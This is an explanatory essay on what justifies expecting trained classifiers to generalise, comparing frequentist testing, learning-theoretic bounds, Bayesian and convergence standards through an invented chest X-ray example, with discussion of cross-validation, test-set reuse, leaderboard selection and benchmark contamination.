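# Justifying the generalisation of trained models: Bayesian, frequentist, learning-theoretic and convergence standards compared

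## What does it mean for a trained model to generalise?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer fits a function to examples that people have labelled and then applies it to unlabelled cases. Spam filters, handwriting recognition systems and many medical imaging tools work this way. The function generalises to the extent that it correctly labels cases that were not used to fit it. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked what justifies expecting a function to generalise, and their answers rest on different assumptions and offer different guarantees.

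In an invented example, Hospital A wants software to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its engineers fit a classifier to 50,000 of the hospital's images and test it on 10,000 others from the same hospital. Radiologists have found a collapsed lung in 300 of the test images, and the classifier flags all 300. It also raises 200 false alarms among the other 9,700. Hospital B, in another city, now wants to use the classifier.

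### Inputs, labels and error

Here, an input *x* is an image, and its label *y* is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. The training sample *S* is a list of m = 50,000 such pairs, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ). A model *h*, often called a hypothesis or a classifier in textbooks, is a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including those no one has seen yet. A learning algorithm *L* is a rule that takes a training sample and returns a model, so h = L(S).

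The algorithm searches only a hypothesis class, a set of models that the engineers choose beforehand. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) imagines a camera that counts seabass in a river. Software reduces each picture to two numbers, the size of the main object and the average brightness, so each picture is a point in a square. One possible class contains every straight line that divides the square, with "seabass" on one side, and the algorithm picks one of these lines. For the X-rays, the class might contain every function that a neural network of a certain design can compute.

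What everybody would like to know is the model's true error, the probability that it mislabels a new case:

R(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

Here (X, Y) is a fresh pair from the probability distribution that generates the data, which governs both which images turn up and how labels go with them. The relation between images and labels can be noisy. Suppose the engineers record only whether each image shows a thin line near the edge of the lung. The made-up probabilities are 0.029 for a line with a collapsed lung, 0.020 for a line with a healthy lung (a fold of skin can look like a line), 0.001 for no line with a collapsed lung, and 0.950 for no line with a healthy lung. A model that flags exactly the images with a line errs on healthy lungs that show one and on collapsed lungs that do not, so its true error is 0.020 + 0.001 = 0.021. No other function of that single feature has a lower error, so more data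 will not push the error below 2.1%, though a fuller description of the images might.

Outside such toy cases nobody knows the source, and nobody can calculate R(h). People can count mistakes. The training error is the share of the training sample that the model gets wrong:

R_S(h) = (number of pairs in S with h(x) ≠ y) / m

The test error is the same fraction, measured on labelled cases that the engineers kept out of training. For the classifier at hospital A it is 200/10,000, or 2%. That is only one percentage point better than a model that labels every lung healthy, which has a test error of 300/10,000, or 3%, and misses every patient who needs treatment. This measure of error counts a false alarm and a missed collapse as equally bad, so a hospital that considers one worse has to weight them differently before it asks about generalisation.

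Training error can be misleading. Suppose a model stores the 50,000 training images with their labels, repeats the stored label when it sees one of those images again, and answers "healthy" to everything else. Its training error is zero, but on 10,000 new images it does exactly as well as a model that calls every lung healthy. Under the law of large numbers, a model's share of mistakes on a growing sample converges in probability to its true error if the model is fixed in advance. Here, the algorithm chose the model because it fitted the sample. Sterkenburg explains that covering such a choice requires a stronger result, one that holds for all the models in the class at once. The difficulty does not arise in the same form with test data, because the model is already fixed when the test begins.

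### What old and new cases must have in common

Speaking of "the" true error assumes that the old and new cases come from one source. The usual way to make this precise is to assume that the cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Lin (2024) gives a simple version for a coin, in which the probability of heads stays constant and the tosses are independent. For X-rays, the assumption means that every pair of image and label is drawn independently from the same distribution.

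The assumption is very weak in one respect. Lin points out that it rules out no sequence of results, since it is logically possible for a fair coin to land heads forever. Guarantees built on the assumption therefore hold only with some probability. A hospital could draw 50,000 images exactly as the assumption requires and still get a very unrepresentative sample.

In another respect, the assumption that cases are independent and share a distribution is demanding, and whether it holds depends on how the data were gathered. Drawing balls at random from an urn, with replacement, would satisfy it. Hospital A could do the same with images from a fixed archive, though its claims would then concern that archive. Ordinary data collection can violate the assumption. If one patient contributes six images, the six are not independent. If the radiology department buys a new scanner in July, or the radiologists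 change their criteria for a small collapse, the cases before and after do not share a distribution. Opinions differ on how often the assumption is realistic. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks it may be realistic "in some situations", and cites Glenn Shafer as more sceptical.

A weaker assumption is often enough. Cases are exchangeable if the order in which they arrive carries no information, which is to say that every reordering of a sequence has the same probability as the original:

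P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z_π(1), …, z_π(n)) for every permutation π

where each z is a pair of image and label. Cases that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, but the converse fails. Suppose someone draws two images from the 10,000 test images without putting the first one back. If the first shows a collapsed lung, the chance that the second does so too drops from 3% to 299/9,999, so the draws are not independent. Yet "collapsed, then healthy" has probability (300/10,000) × (9,700/9,999), and "healthy, then collapsed" has (9,700/10,000) × (300/9,999). Both come to about 2.91%.

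A practical advantage of exchangeability is that people can create it by shuffling. If hospital A pools its 60,000 images, shuffles them, and splits them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, every order is equally likely, however the images were collected. This makes the training and test images exchangeable with each other, but it does not make next year's patients exchangeable with last year's. Even within hospital A, if a patient has images in both sets, a model can score higher on the test by using features specific to that patient, which will not help it with new patients. Shuffling patients instead of images, and keeping each patient's images together, avoids this problem.

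Hospital A cannot make hospital B's patients part of the same sequence by anything it does with its own data. When deployment data come from a different source (distribution shift), the test at A measures the model's true error on A's distribution, but B needs the true error on its own. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, calls the assumption of a common distribution the most serious drawback of the basic theory of learning. He writes that the assumption fits a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not a scientist who predicts kinds of phenomena that no one has observed. Hospital B falls between these cases, because its patients have the same organs and the same disease but may be X-rayed on different scanners and for different reasons.

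Even "distribution-free" results rest on assumptions about the source of the data. The term means that a guarantee holds for every distribution in a very large class, as *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) observes, and membership of that class may require that the data be i.i.d. An engineer who relies on such a result need not know the source distribution, but still has to believe that one exists and does not change.

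### Three claims about one classifier

Even if the source does not change, a salesman who tells hospital B that the classifier "is reliable" could mean any of three things.

He could mean that this model's error is low, say R(h) ≤ 3%. That is a claim about one finished function and one source. A good test would support it just as well if a radiologist had written the function by hand, because the claim does not depend on how the function was produced.

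He could mean that the procedure which produced the model usually gives low error, so that P[R(L(S)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the probability of failure. The outer probability is now over the training samples that the hospital might have drawn. The procedure is good if, for example, 95 out of a hundred hospitals with identical sources would get a model with error below 3% when each collected its own 50,000 images and ran the same algorithm. It is equally good for the five that would get a poor model. Conversely, a bad procedure sometimes produces an excellent model.

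Or he could mean that the model's label for the next patient is right, which is a claim about one event, that h(x) = y for the image now on the screen.

Before the draw, the hospital can say that the training error will probably be close to the true error. After the draw it has one sample and one model, and Sterkenburg warns that the earlier statement does not entail that *this* model, with its low training error, probably has a low true error. He mentions two ways to argue from the procedure to the model. Following R. A. Fisher, one argues that either the two errors are close or something exceptional has happened, and sets the exception aside. Following Jerzy Neyman, one adopts a policy of always acting as if the errors were close, and accepts that the policy will be wrong a small fraction of the time. Neither argument helps a hospital with specific reason to think its own case is exceptional.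 If A learns that by bad luck almost all its training images came from a single ward, the good record of the other ninety-odd hospitals gives it little reason to trust its own model.

A separate test set simplifies the statistics, but Sterkenburg notes that the same problem of interpretation remains, since the guarantee still concerns what would happen over repeated tests. *Philosophical foundations of statistics* (2026) describes a related division between schools of statistics, in which frequentist methods estimate the uncertainty of the measuring procedure and Bayesian methods estimate the uncertainty of the quantity measured.

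Even if the classifier's true error rate is exactly 2%, it does not follow that each patient's label has a 98% chance of being right. In the invented example, the classifier flagged 500 test images, and 300 of those showed a collapsed lung, so a flag was right 60% of the time. It passed the other 9,500 images, and all of them were healthy. The 2% is an average over these two very unequal groups. Patients can also be grouped in many other ways, such as by age, scanner or ward, and each group has its own error rate. Each patient belongs to many such groups, and the doctor cannot tell from the overall error rate which group's rate to use.

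Some philosophers would add that an error rate, even one for a narrow subgroup, is not quite the right kind of evidence about an individual. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) compares a belief based on a reliable model with a belief about who caused a crash that rests only on statistics about which buses run in the area. The belief about the crash may be true, and forming beliefs this way may produce more truths than errors, but the statistics have no direct connection with that crash. On this view, a doctor could be justified in believing the classifier and still not *know* that the patient's lung has collapsed. A well-founded probability may still be all she needs to decide on treatment.

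### Hume's problem and four replies

All three claims face an older problem, which David Hume set out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and more briefly in 1748. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates it with bread. People conclude that the next piece will nourish them because similar-looking bread has done so before. Hume accepted that people make such inferences all the time, but asked what supports the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. He recognised two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, which uses logic alone, cannot support the step, because the next piece of bread, or the next X-ray, could break the pattern without contradiction. A probable argument, which draws on experience, is circular, because it relies on the same practice of extending past experience to new cases that it is meant to support.

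Sterkenburg likens the i.i.d. assumption to the old assumption that nature is uniform, and says that the problem of induction survives it. One reason is that evidence for a stable source can only come from the past. Another is that a stable source could still label unseen images in any way, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning algorithm beats the others when performance is averaged evenly over all possible labellings. Aaronson says that learning theory describes a nontrivial class of situations in which induction is guaranteed to work with high probability. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* points out that the assumptions of the probability model deductively guarantee the inductions, which makes them "not very inductive at all". Both can be right, because Hume's problem has stronger and weaker versions. According to Zhao, in *A Statistical Learning Approach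 to a Problem of Induction*, the strongest version is that no inductive rule without assumptions is well justified, and no theorem that starts from assumptions could refute that. The weakest is a challenge to state good rules and apply them, which mathematics can help people do.

Four families of justification address the weaker challenge. Frequentist testing runs the trained model on new labelled cases and calculates how often such a test would mislead if repeated many times. Its probabilities describe these repetitions, not the true error, which is unknown but fixed and so has no probability, as *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) explains for unknown parameters in general. Statistical learning theory starts earlier, with the learning algorithm and its hypothesis class, and bounds the gap between training error and true error for all models in the class at once.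 The bound holds for any source of i.i.d. data, provided the class is not too rich for the sample size.

A Bayesian analysis starts with degrees of belief about the source (the prior), updates them on the data, and ends with a probability, given this particular sample, that the true error is below 3% or that the next label is right. Strict subjective Bayesians defend this method on the ground that no other way of handling degrees of belief is coherent. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports that this argument is more fundamental for them than any claim that the method predicts best. The Peircean standard is named after the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who justified a method of inquiry on the ground that, if people persist in it, it "must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, takes "must" to cover every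 possible world that the inquirer's background assumption leaves open. For statistical problems, where certainty is impossible, he asks for a high chance of getting close to the truth once the sample is large enough.

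## What does a good score on held-out data establish?

Frequentist testing is the simplest of these four justifications. Hospital A's classifier, h, mislabelled 200 of its 10,000 test images. If the images are independent draws from one source, probability theory limits how often the error rate on a test of this size will differ from the classifier's error rate across the whole source by more than a given amount. The limit holds for any source and any classifier, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

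### The margin of error for one fixed model

Score each test image 1 if h gets it wrong and 0 if h gets it right. The engineers fixed h before the test began, so the scores are n independent draws of a variable whose average is the true error R(h). The test error, R_T(h), is the mean of the n scores. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that such a mean strays far from its expected value:

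P[|R_T(h) − R(h)| > ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a positive random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. For any s > 0, the test error exceeds the true error by ε or more exactly when exp(sn(R_T − R)) is at least exp(snε). Because the test examples are independent, the average of exp(sn(R_T − R)) is a product of n equal factors, and for scores between 0 and 1 each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(n(s²/8 − sε)). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the probability that the test error is too low by ε or more, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

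To get a 95% guarantee, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For n = 10,000 this gives 0.0136. Before the test, hospital A can therefore say that its test error will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true error with probability at least 95%. After measuring a test error of 2%, it reports an interval from 0.6% to 3.4%. Halving the margin would take four times as many images.

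That interval is wider than it needs to be, because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for a classifier with a true error of 50%, whose test error varies from one test to another with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. At a true error of 2%, the standard deviation is only 0.14 points. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the hospital can use that distribution to calculate which true error rates are compatible with a count of 200. A test would produce 200 or more errors about 2.5% of the time if the true error were 1.73%, and 200 or fewer about 2.5% of the time if it were 2.29%. The range between these two rates is called the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval.

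The difference matters to hospital A, because a program that calls every lung healthy has an error of 3%. The exact interval rules out an error that high for the classifier, but Hoeffding's interval does not. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because it applies to any score between 0 and 1, including one that penalises missing a collapsed lung more than raising a false alarm, and its simple formula extends easily to many models.

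Both intervals depend on the test results being independent. Suppose the 10,000 images came from 2,000 patients with five images each, and the classifier got all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. The test would then contain 2,000 independent results, and Hoeffding's margin would be 3.0 points instead of 1.4.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure, because the interval's end points depend on which images are sampled, while R(h) is fixed. If a hundred hospitals each tested this classifier on their own 10,000 images from the same source, about 95 of the hundred intervals would contain R(h). Once hospital A has its interval, the statement that R(h) lies between 1.7% and 2.3% is either true or false. Sterkenburg observes that anyone who now calls it "probably" true must mean an epistemic probability, a measure of how much confidence the evidence warrants,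 and the theorem does not involve such probabilities.

Hypothesis tests work the same way. Suppose a regulator clears a classifier only if it makes 270 errors or fewer on 10,000 images. A classifier with a true error of exactly 3% would pass about 4% of the time, and a worse one less often. Lin (2024), in *Frequentist Statistics as Internalist Reliabilism*, defines a test's significance level roughly by requiring that the probability of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis be low in every possible world that the background assumptions allow and in which the hypothesis is true. Lin offers this as an internalist reading of frequentism, on which justification depends on what the inquirer takes for granted. Here the hypothesis is that the true error is 3% or more, and the background assumptions allow every world in which the images are i.i.d. If the test images are not independent, the actual world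 is not one of these, and the regulator has no guarantee.

The guarantee can hold even when most of the classifiers the regulator clears are bad. If 1,000 companies submit classifiers, of which 990 have a true error of 3% and ten have a true error of 2%, the regulator will clear about 40 of the bad ones and almost certainly all ten good ones. About four out of five cleared classifiers are then bad, although the rule has cleared only about 4% of the bad ones, as guaranteed.

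Neyman could accept this record, since his policy only has to keep its long-run error rates low and doesn't require the regulator to believe anything about a particular classifier. Fisher's argument, which relies on dismissing exceptional coincidences, does apply to a particular classifier. If hospital A's classifier had a true error of 3% or more, the chance of seeing 200 errors or fewer would be less than one in a hundred million, and almost everyone would dismiss that possibility. The argument is much weaker for a classifier with 270 errors, because its owner has to dismiss a one-in-25 coincidence, and a regulator who tests a thousand products will see dozens of those.

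Neither argument uses the fact that only ten in a thousand submissions were good. A Bayesian analysis puts such facts into the prior. With a prior that treats all error rates alike, however, it gives nearly the same interval for 200 errors in 10,000. Sterkenburg leaves the dispute open but accepts, for his own argument, that frequentist guarantees provide justification. Fisher's step requires very little when the result is as lopsided as hospital A's and there is no special reason for suspicion. It requires more when the result is marginal or somebody has picked it out from many others.

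### Failures too rare to appear in the test

The classifier flagged all 300 collapsed lungs in the test, but its true miss rate need not be zero. If it misses a share p of collapsed lungs, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, a quick approximation works for any test without a failure:

upper 95% bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

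Statisticians call this the rule of three. For hospital A it gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1%. One miss among the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. The other 9,700 images do not affect the bound, because the model cannot miss a collapse in a healthy lung. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 collapsed lungs without a miss, or about 100,000 images if 3% show a collapse.

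For very rare and very serious failures, the amount of testing required becomes prohibitive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the rule of three requires 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed model, so strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the manufacturer changes the software.

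### What cross-validation estimates

Hospital A had enough labelled images to hold back a sixth of them for testing. Researchers with a few hundred cases often have too few to set aside a test set, so they use cross-validation instead. They split the cases at random into, say, ten groups, fit a model to nine of them, and count its mistakes on the tenth. They repeat this until every group has served once as the test set, then average the results. They then usually fit a final model to all the cases and use that one.

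The average therefore comes from ten models that nobody will deploy. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, asked what this average estimates. It might estimate the true error of the final model, or the average true error of all the models the same algorithm would produce from different training sets of the same size. A doctor about to use the final model wants the first, while a researcher comparing two algorithms may want the second.

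Bates and colleagues proved that cross-validation estimates the average error across possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model that was fitted. Their theorem covers least-squares linear regression with normal noise of constant variance. In this setting, for fixed inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. The estimate depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted values), the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, and a classical result shows that residuals and coefficients are independent. So if unlucky training data produce an unusually bad model in this setting, the cross-validation estimate will not reveal it. The theorem does not extend to classifiers in general, but they cite earlier work which found that cross-validation tracks the error of the particular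 model only weakly.

The usual margins of error are also too narrow. They are calculated as if the individual errors were independent, but every case is used for both training and testing, so the results from different groups are correlated. In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 90 cases with 1,000 features each, only four of which were related to the label. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. Bengio and Grandvalet had shown in 2004 that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the standard error from a single round of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues propose running cross-validation inside cross-validation to measure the variance, which brought the miss rate close to the intended level in many of their examples.

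A single held-out test avoids these problems only if the hospital deploys the same model it tested. Engineers are often tempted to refit the model on all 60,000 images after the test to avoid wasting data. The new model will probably be a little better, but it has not been tested on held-out images.

### Choosing models by their test scores

Hospital A might have 1,000 candidate classifiers and test them all on the same 10,000 images. If the engineers fixed all the candidates beforehand, the guarantee needs only a small repair. The probability that at least one of k events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine this with Hoeffding's inequality:

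P[some test error is more than ε from its true error] ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

The 95% margin grows from 1.4 points for one classifier to 2.3 for 1,000, and to only 3.0 for a million. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of k, the number of classifiers, a hospital can compare a great many models if it reports the wider margin.

The winner's score is misleading if it is reported as though the winner had been the only candidate. Suppose all 1,000 classifiers have a true error of 2% and make their mistakes independently. The luckiest will make only about 156 errors in the test. The usual exact confidence interval for its error runs from about 1.3% to 1.8%, which excludes the true 2%.

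Engineers rarely fix all their candidate models before testing. They test a model, change it in response to the score and test again, so each new model depends on the test data through the earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies, because its proof assumes that the test cases were drawn independently of the model.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how easily a held-out score can mislead when the same data helped to choose the classifier. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 numerical attributes, and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets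 and exceeded a modest threshold in both. She then built a classifier from a majority vote of the 500 most strongly correlated attributes. It scored over 63% on the held-out data and 50% on new data.

By chance alone, about 5% of the useless attributes, or some 500, will pass both checks. Each of them has a correlation of about 0.015 with the label on the held-out set. Adding up 500 such attributes gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise with a standard deviation of 22.4, which is enough to produce the right answer 63% of the time. With 10,000 held-out cases, Hoeffding's margin for a fixed model would have been 1.4 points, but the actual discrepancy was 13 points.

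Dwork and colleagues also propose a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm compares its average scores on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that there is no sign of overfitting. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out score plus random noise, and counts this against a fixed limit on such answers. The method draws on differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any answer can depend on a single case. The analyst can then ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that they do not overfit too often. In the coin-toss experiment Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and when 20 attributes did carry information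 about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings in these experiments were looser than those the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where the organisers publish a score for every submission. They first describe an attack in which a competitor submits many lists of random labels, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes the majority vote among them for each case. Each list kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance would predict, and the vote combines these advantages. After k submissions, the final list appears better than it is by an amount that grows like √(k/n), where n is the number of labels used for scoring. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels and showed a clear improvement for a list that was still no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

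Under the Ladder, a team sees a new score only when its submission beats its previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. If the margin is one point, a team can improve its reported score at most about a hundred times, however many submissions it makes, which limits the number of possible score histories. Blum and Hardt count these histories and apply the union bound to all the models that could have arisen from them. The error in the best score then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

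The resulting guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 test cases and 1,000 submissions, their theorem gives a margin of error of about 16 points even for the best choice of step, which would be useless to a hospital with a 2% error rate. The method did much better in their simulated attack. A version that sets its own margin showed only the small bias expected from picking the best of many random guesses.

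### How much reuse matters in practice

These examples involve an adversary or an analyst working on pure noise. Machine-learning researchers have tuned their models on the same public test sets for years, and the resulting damage could be large or small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured it by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two famous collections of labelled pictures. They drew candidate pictures from the same sources as the original creators, followed the original labelling instructions, and ran many existing classifiers on the new test sets.

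Every classifier did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. The first is chance in drawing the new test set, which accounts for at most about one point at 95% confidence with 10,000 new images. The second is adaptation, meaning that researchers had fitted their models to the peculiarities of the old test images. The third is a difference between the two sources of images.

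The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each additional point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 points for CIFAR-10). This is evidence that adaptation to the old test images was not the main cause of the lower scores. If it had been, later models should have dropped more, since they came after more years of tuning on those images, and gains on the old test should have brought little or no gain on the new one.

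A further experiment pointed to the difference between sources. To build ImageNet, paid workers had looked at grids of candidate pictures and selected those that showed a given category, such as a breed of dog. Recht and colleagues made three correctly labelled test sets from one pool of candidates. The sets differed in how many workers had selected each picture. On the pictures that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test. On the set that most closely matched the original selection rates, it was 11.8 points lower. This difference of about 14 points is roughly the range of accuracies among the neural networks that researchers had developed since 2012, excluding a few of the weakest.

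The result does not completely rule out harm from test reuse. Recht and colleagues note that adaptation could have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Ruling that out would require new images from exactly the original source, and nobody had set any aside. Competitions on the website Kaggle come closer to providing such data. Organisers usually divide the test data in two, publish scores on one part during the contest, and use the other part only once, for the final ranking. In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had already found the same in a single Kaggle contest on photo quality. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions, the leaderboard barely changed, because there had been little overfitting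 to prevent.

The reason reuse does so little harm is less clear. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers behave roughly like the Ladder without meaning to, because they pay attention to a test score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Recht and colleagues add that the models people try are similar and make many of the same mistakes, so the effective number of candidates may be small. They found little evidence to decide between the two explanations. Either explanation could fail to hold in a field where people behave differently, so these studies support trust in a reused test set only where its users have worked like the researchers studied.

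### Rankings, leaderboards and leaked answers

On the rebuilt tests, the models kept their ranking but not their accuracies. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, bases a general view of benchmarks on this kind of evidence. A benchmark is a shared task with a shared test set on which many groups compete. According to Hardt, its main scientific product is the ranking of models, and evaluating any single model is secondary. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows his phrase "iron rule" for the custom of justifying a new algorithm chiefly by showing that it beats the best existing score.

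Rankings are statistically easier to establish than error rates because two classifiers can be compared on the same images. Suppose a second classifier makes 230 errors on hospital A's test, against 200 for the first, and 190 of those errors are shared. The exact confidence intervals for their error rates overlap, but only the first is wrong on 10 images and only the second on 40. If the classifiers were equally good, each of these 50 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven in the first one's favour would occur less than once in 50,000 tests. The hospital can therefore be very confident that the first is better on this source while remaining unsure of its error rate by half a percentage point. Hospital B needs to know whether the error rate on its own patients is tolerable, which it cannot learn from a ranking.

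Rankings are less reliable when competitors can choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

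To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, and a company that publishes the higher score gets a better rank by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This live experiment is better evidence than the paper's simulations, which are reported as showing a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and they disclose this.

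Private testing also gave companies more of the questions visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test set that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

For models trained on text from the internet, the training data may include the test cases, which is known as contamination. A model that has seen the answers is like the program that memorised its training images, and no margin of error for fresh cases applies to it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in twelve public software projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). A model passes a task if its code change passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls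 the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends that developers stop relying on it.

The same audit found a second fault, which was that some tests rejected correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests. A programmer who solved every task properly but could not guess what the faulty tests required might therefore score no more than about 84%. Near that ceiling, a higher score could mean that a model was more capable or that it remembered the published solutions. Sampling error for 500 independent tasks and a score of 80.9% would be about 3.5 points, but that figure accounts for neither fault.

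OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

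## When can performance on the training data be trusted?

Held-out tests use up labelled cases, and reusing the tests or leaking their answers can make them unreliable. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the training error alone is a good guide to the true error. Whether these conditions hold depends mainly on how wide a range of models the learning algorithm could choose from.

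### Why a good fit can mislead

For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the error rate on 50,000 images is within 0.6 percentage points of the true error rate, with 95% probability. This guarantee does not hold if the algorithm chose the model because it scored well on those same images, as with a reused test set. Whether the chosen model gets one image wrong then depends on all the other images too, and its average score tends to overstate its accuracy.

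A small example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose someone labels 20 images by tossing a coin, and the class contains 2²⁰ models, each of which also labels the images by coin toss. Each model has less than one chance in a million of matching all 20 labels, but the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If one does, an algorithm that searches for the best fit will find it and report a training error of zero, although the model's true error is 50%. The guarantee for a fixed model is correct for every model in the class, but the search selects one of the rare cases where it fails.

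### Counting the models

The remedy is the union bound, which already covered 1,000 candidates sharing one test set. Here it covers every model in the hypothesis class H, provided that the engineers settled on the class before they saw the training sample. If |H| is the number of models and m the number of training cases, then

P[some h in H has |R_S(h) − R(h)| > ε] ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

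|R_S(h) − R(h)| ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Because the statement holds for all the models at once, it also holds for whichever one the algorithm picks, however it picks.

Suppose hospital A's classifier has 100 adjustable numbers, or weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are then at most 2³²⁰⁰ possible models, a number with 964 digits but a natural logarithm of only 2,218. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the gap between training error and true error is at most 14.9 percentage points for all of these models.

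Remarkably, a sample of this size provides some information about so many models, but the result would not help the hospital much. A classifier with a training error of 2% could have a true error of 17%, compared with 3% for a program that labels every lung healthy. Reducing the gap between training error and true error to one percentage point would take about 11 million images. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 32 would halve the gap.

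### Two guarantees for the best-fitting model

A class has the property of uniform convergence if a large enough sample makes all its training errors trustworthy together. More exactly, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ there must be a sample size, the same for every source of i.i.d. data, from which point on

P[|R_S(h) − R(h)| ≤ ε for all h in H] ≥ 1 − δ

Because "for all h in H" is inside the probability, training error must be close to true error for every hypothesis in the class on the same sample. Every finite class meets this condition once the sample size reaches (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

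The simplest learning algorithm to which this applies is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which returns a model with the fewest training mistakes. Let ĥ be that model, h* the model in the class with the lowest true error, and g the largest gap that uniform convergence allows. Then, except with probability δ,

R(ĥ) ≤ R_S(ĥ) + g ≤ R_S(h*) + g ≤ R(h*) + 2g

The first step applies the gap to ĥ. The second holds because ĥ has the lowest training error in the class, which includes h*. The third applies the gap to h*.

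Sterkenburg separates two guarantees in this chain. The first is that training error is informative, so the hospital can add g to R_S(ĥ) to get an upper bound on the true error. The second, which he calls reliability, is that the chosen model is nearly the best in its class. If the best straight line through the seabass data errs on 40% of pictures, ERM will reliably find a line almost as good, but that line will be too inaccurate to use. However, the training error will also be near 40%, so the engineers will know that they need a different class.

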